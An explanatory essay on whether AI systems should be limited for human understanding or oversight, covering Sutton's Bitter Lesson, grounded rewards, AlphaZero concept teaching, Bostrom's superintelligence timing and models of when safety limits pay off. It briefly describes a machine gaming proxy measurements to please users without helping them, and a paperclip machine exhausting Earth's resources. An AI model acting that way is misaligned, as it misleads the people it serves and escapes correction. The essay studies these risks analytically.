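Go fits a pattern that Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, finds throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, and this helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from examples replaced hand-designed methods such as searching for edges.

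Sutton explains the pattern by the falling cost of computation, which improves methods that can use any amount of computation but not methods that depend on what their designers know. Michie and Johnston used the same trend to argue that society could afford transparent programs. They may both be right, since a program that people can understand gets cheaper to run every year but also falls further behind programs that don't have to be understandable.

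All four of Sutton's examples have a clear measure of success, such as winning the game or recognising the word. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how many problems are like this. Sutton also objects specifically to building human ideas into machines, which is a form of likeness standard, and not to human limits in general. His examples don't show that checking a machine's results makes the machine weaker.

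His last point, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", is a bigger problem for people who want to understand machines. He thinks engineers should therefore build only methods for discovering this complexity. If he is right, no short description will capture what a capable machine knows, and a rule that people must be able to follow its reasoning will restrict it more as it learns more.

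### Judging actions by their results

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) extends the argument to language models, which learn from human writing and often from people who rate their answers. Silver and Sutton call such ratings "human prejudgement", because the rater decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. The machine can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate, and they say this usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling" on its performance. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences. An AI language tutor could learn from its pupils' exam results, and a program that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength.

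MONA deliberately accepts such a ceiling, though it is higher than it may sound, because judging a plan is often easier than producing one.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes formal proofs, learned without human raters. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written and generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker. It then became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

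Silver and Sutton also point out that human reasoning contains mistakes. A machine trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and it would have needed experiments to find out that this was wrong. This is a good argument for letting machines test their ideas, but a weaker one for abandoning human ways of thinking, because humans corrected that mistake themselves and went on to develop quantum mechanics.

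The main objection is that most human activities have no score. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier programs of this kind never moved from games to open-ended problems with "seemingly ill-defined rewards". They propose a second network that turns a person's goal into a combination of measurements and adjusts that combination when the person is dissatisfied. If someone wants to get fitter, for example, their assistant might learn from their resting heart rate, sleep and number of steps.

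Each of these measurements can improve without the person getting fitter. Beta blockers lower the resting heart rate, for example. The user may notice and complain, but then the system depends on human judgement again, and a machine can learn to please people without helping them. Judging results is still better than judging proposals when the results are quick and obvious, as with a cake recipe, but it is much less useful for a pension plan. A proof checker gives mathematics a score almost as clear as the one in Go, so the large amount of machine-made mathematics in 2026 doesn't refute the objection.

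Investors seem willing to bet that the idea will spread. *Learning from experience* (2026) reports that Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round.

Silver and Sutton concede that machines acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and may become harder to interpret as they move away from human thinking. They hope people will correct a bad reward by trial and error, which works for mistakes that people notice in time and can survive. For example, they hope people would change the goal of a paperclip-making machine before it uses up the Earth's resources.

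### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If machines can teach people what they discover, less is lost by requiring machines to be understandable. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether such teaching is possible at the highest level of chess.

They represent a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern of activity in AlphaZero's network. When AlphaZero plans a move, it compares many lines of play. Let z⁺ be the network's activity at some point in the line it chose, and z⁻ its activity at the same point in a worse line. The researchers looked for a v that satisfies

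v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Roughly, the concept has to be at least as present in the line AlphaZero preferred as in the one it rejected. Many lists satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero and leaves out irrelevant information. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

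The researchers then removed most of the candidate concepts in two steps. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving it, trained that version on some of the positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To test whether a concept was new, they tried to reconstruct it from patterns in human grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better. Fewer than two candidates in 100 survived both steps.

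The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first attempted a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no explanations in words. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
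|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour mattered because the pawn's advance exposed Black's king. White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade of nine points for six, and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

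Four people are too few to settle much, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so the players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves in general. The paper also seems to understate its uncertainty. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the results for the 13 concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice this larger standard error.

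The study suggests that teaching can expand what people understand, but slowly. Some of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the new puzzles, even though the researchers had already discarded nearly every concept that was hard to teach. However, the puzzles required players to find moves, which is harder than following them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a further obstacle in another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but this fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength.

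Developers also had to let AlphaZero exceed human understanding before people could learn anything new from it. That is harmless in chess. In other fields, developers could let a machine explore freely in a simulation and use its methods only after people have learned them. This would preserve many discoveries but delay their use.

### What waiting costs

If machines could find cures sooner, waiting would mean more deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and faster medical research could save some of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers the interests of people already alive and concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone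 dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 445*.

A much simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows how high the acceptable risk can get. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live, and superintelligence would raise this to 400. If it kills everyone with probability p, people can expect (1 − p) × 400 years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below 90 per cent. If superintelligence would raise the average only to 50 years, the highest acceptable risk is 20 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends almost entirely on how much longer people would live.

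This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas most supporters of human limits would accept a delay. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If the risk today is 20 per cent, a year's delay helps the people now alive as a group if it lowers the risk to less than about 19.4 per cent. A ten-year delay would have to lower it to about 13.5 per cent. So if safety research is progressing quickly, a short delay can be worthwhile even if only people now alive count. Bostrom often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

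The usual reply is that people can lift a limit that turns out to be unnecessary, whereas extinction is permanent and would also prevent all future generations. Bostrom could answer that death is just as irreversible for somebody who dies while waiting. However, in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he left out the perspective of minimising extinction risk, and that other factors are important too. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

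A reader of the LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, objected that people want more than long and healthy lives, and may also want the world not to end or to live in a world they understand. The reply agreed that people have such preferences. If people do want to understand their world, a rule that keeps machines understandable has some value even if it never prevents a disaster.

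### When a limit is worth its price

Suppose a limit lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp, from p to p − Δp. Let L be the loss if the disaster happens, and B the benefit people give up by accepting the limit. Without the limit, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is (p − Δp) × L, plus the forgone benefit B. The limit is therefore worth accepting when

Δp × L > B, or equivalently Δp > B/L.

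The figures in this table are illustrative and measured in lives.

| Machine | Whose lives count | Benefit forgone (B) | Loss in a disaster (L) | The limit must lower the risk by more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reader in one hospital | Its patients | 5 | 50 | 10 percentage points |
| Research AI that makes modest discoveries | People alive today | 10 million | 8 billion | 0.125 points |
| Research AI that makes great discoveries | People alive today | 2 billion | 8 billion | 25 points |
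| Research AI that makes great discoveries | Future people too | 2 billion | 1 trillion | 0.2 points |

The last two rows describe the same machine and the same limit, but counting future people lowers the threshold from 25 points to 0.2. Two people who agree on all the technical facts can therefore still disagree about the limit. In Go, where a bad move harms nobody, L is close to zero and hardly any limit would be worth having.

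A capability ceiling usually sacrifices much more benefit than a rule that requires formal proofs or readable reasoning, so a small reduction in risk could justify such a rule but not a ceiling.

Δp is the hardest number to estimate. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose training machines by debate and was later chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks that AI companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will (interview with Reed, 2026). If experts can't say whether the risk is 2 or 20 per cent, they can hardly tell whether a limit lowers it by 0.2 percentage points. Δp can even be negative, for instance if a machine's explanations are wrong but people trust it more because they are clear.

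### When only some developers accept the limit

The calculation so far assumes that whoever accepts the limit would also bear the whole loss from a disaster. A company that limits its own machine gives up most of the benefit, B, in lost sales, but would bear only a small part of the loss, L. If it would bear 1 per cent of L, the reduction in risk needed to make the limit worthwhile for the company is 100 times the reduction needed to make it worthwhile for society.

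*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even more. It adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger. Suppose a developer will accept a 10 per cent risk of disaster, but its machine has a 15 per cent risk, so it keeps the machine switched off. If a new safety technique cuts the risk to 8 per cent, the developer switches the machine on, and the world faces an 8 per cent risk from it instead of none.

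Competition can also cancel the benefit of a limit. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a limit would cut a developer's chance to 0.5 per cent.

| What the developers do | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody accepts the limit | 9.6 per cent |
| One accepts it, and the others carry on as before | 8.2 per cent |
| One accepts it, and the others take more risks to win its customers (2.5 per cent each) | 10.1 per cent |
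| All five accept it | 2.5 per cent |

A developer that accepts the limit alone gives up performance and can lose customers to rivals, while reducing the risk only slightly or even increasing it. If all five developers accept it, each still gives up some performance, but none loses customers to a rival without the limit, and the risk falls by about three quarters. Each company might therefore support a binding rule even if it would not accept the limit alone. A company that limits itself may still do well if hospitals or banks prefer a machine they can question.

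A binding rule also needs inspectors who can tell whether everyone is following it. They can count chips and measure computation, but they would have a much harder time confirming that a rival's machine reasons in a way people can follow, because a company could show them a readable model and privately run a more capable one. Governments may therefore choose a cap on computation, which they can enforce, even if requiring machines to be understandable would give up fewer useful discoveries.
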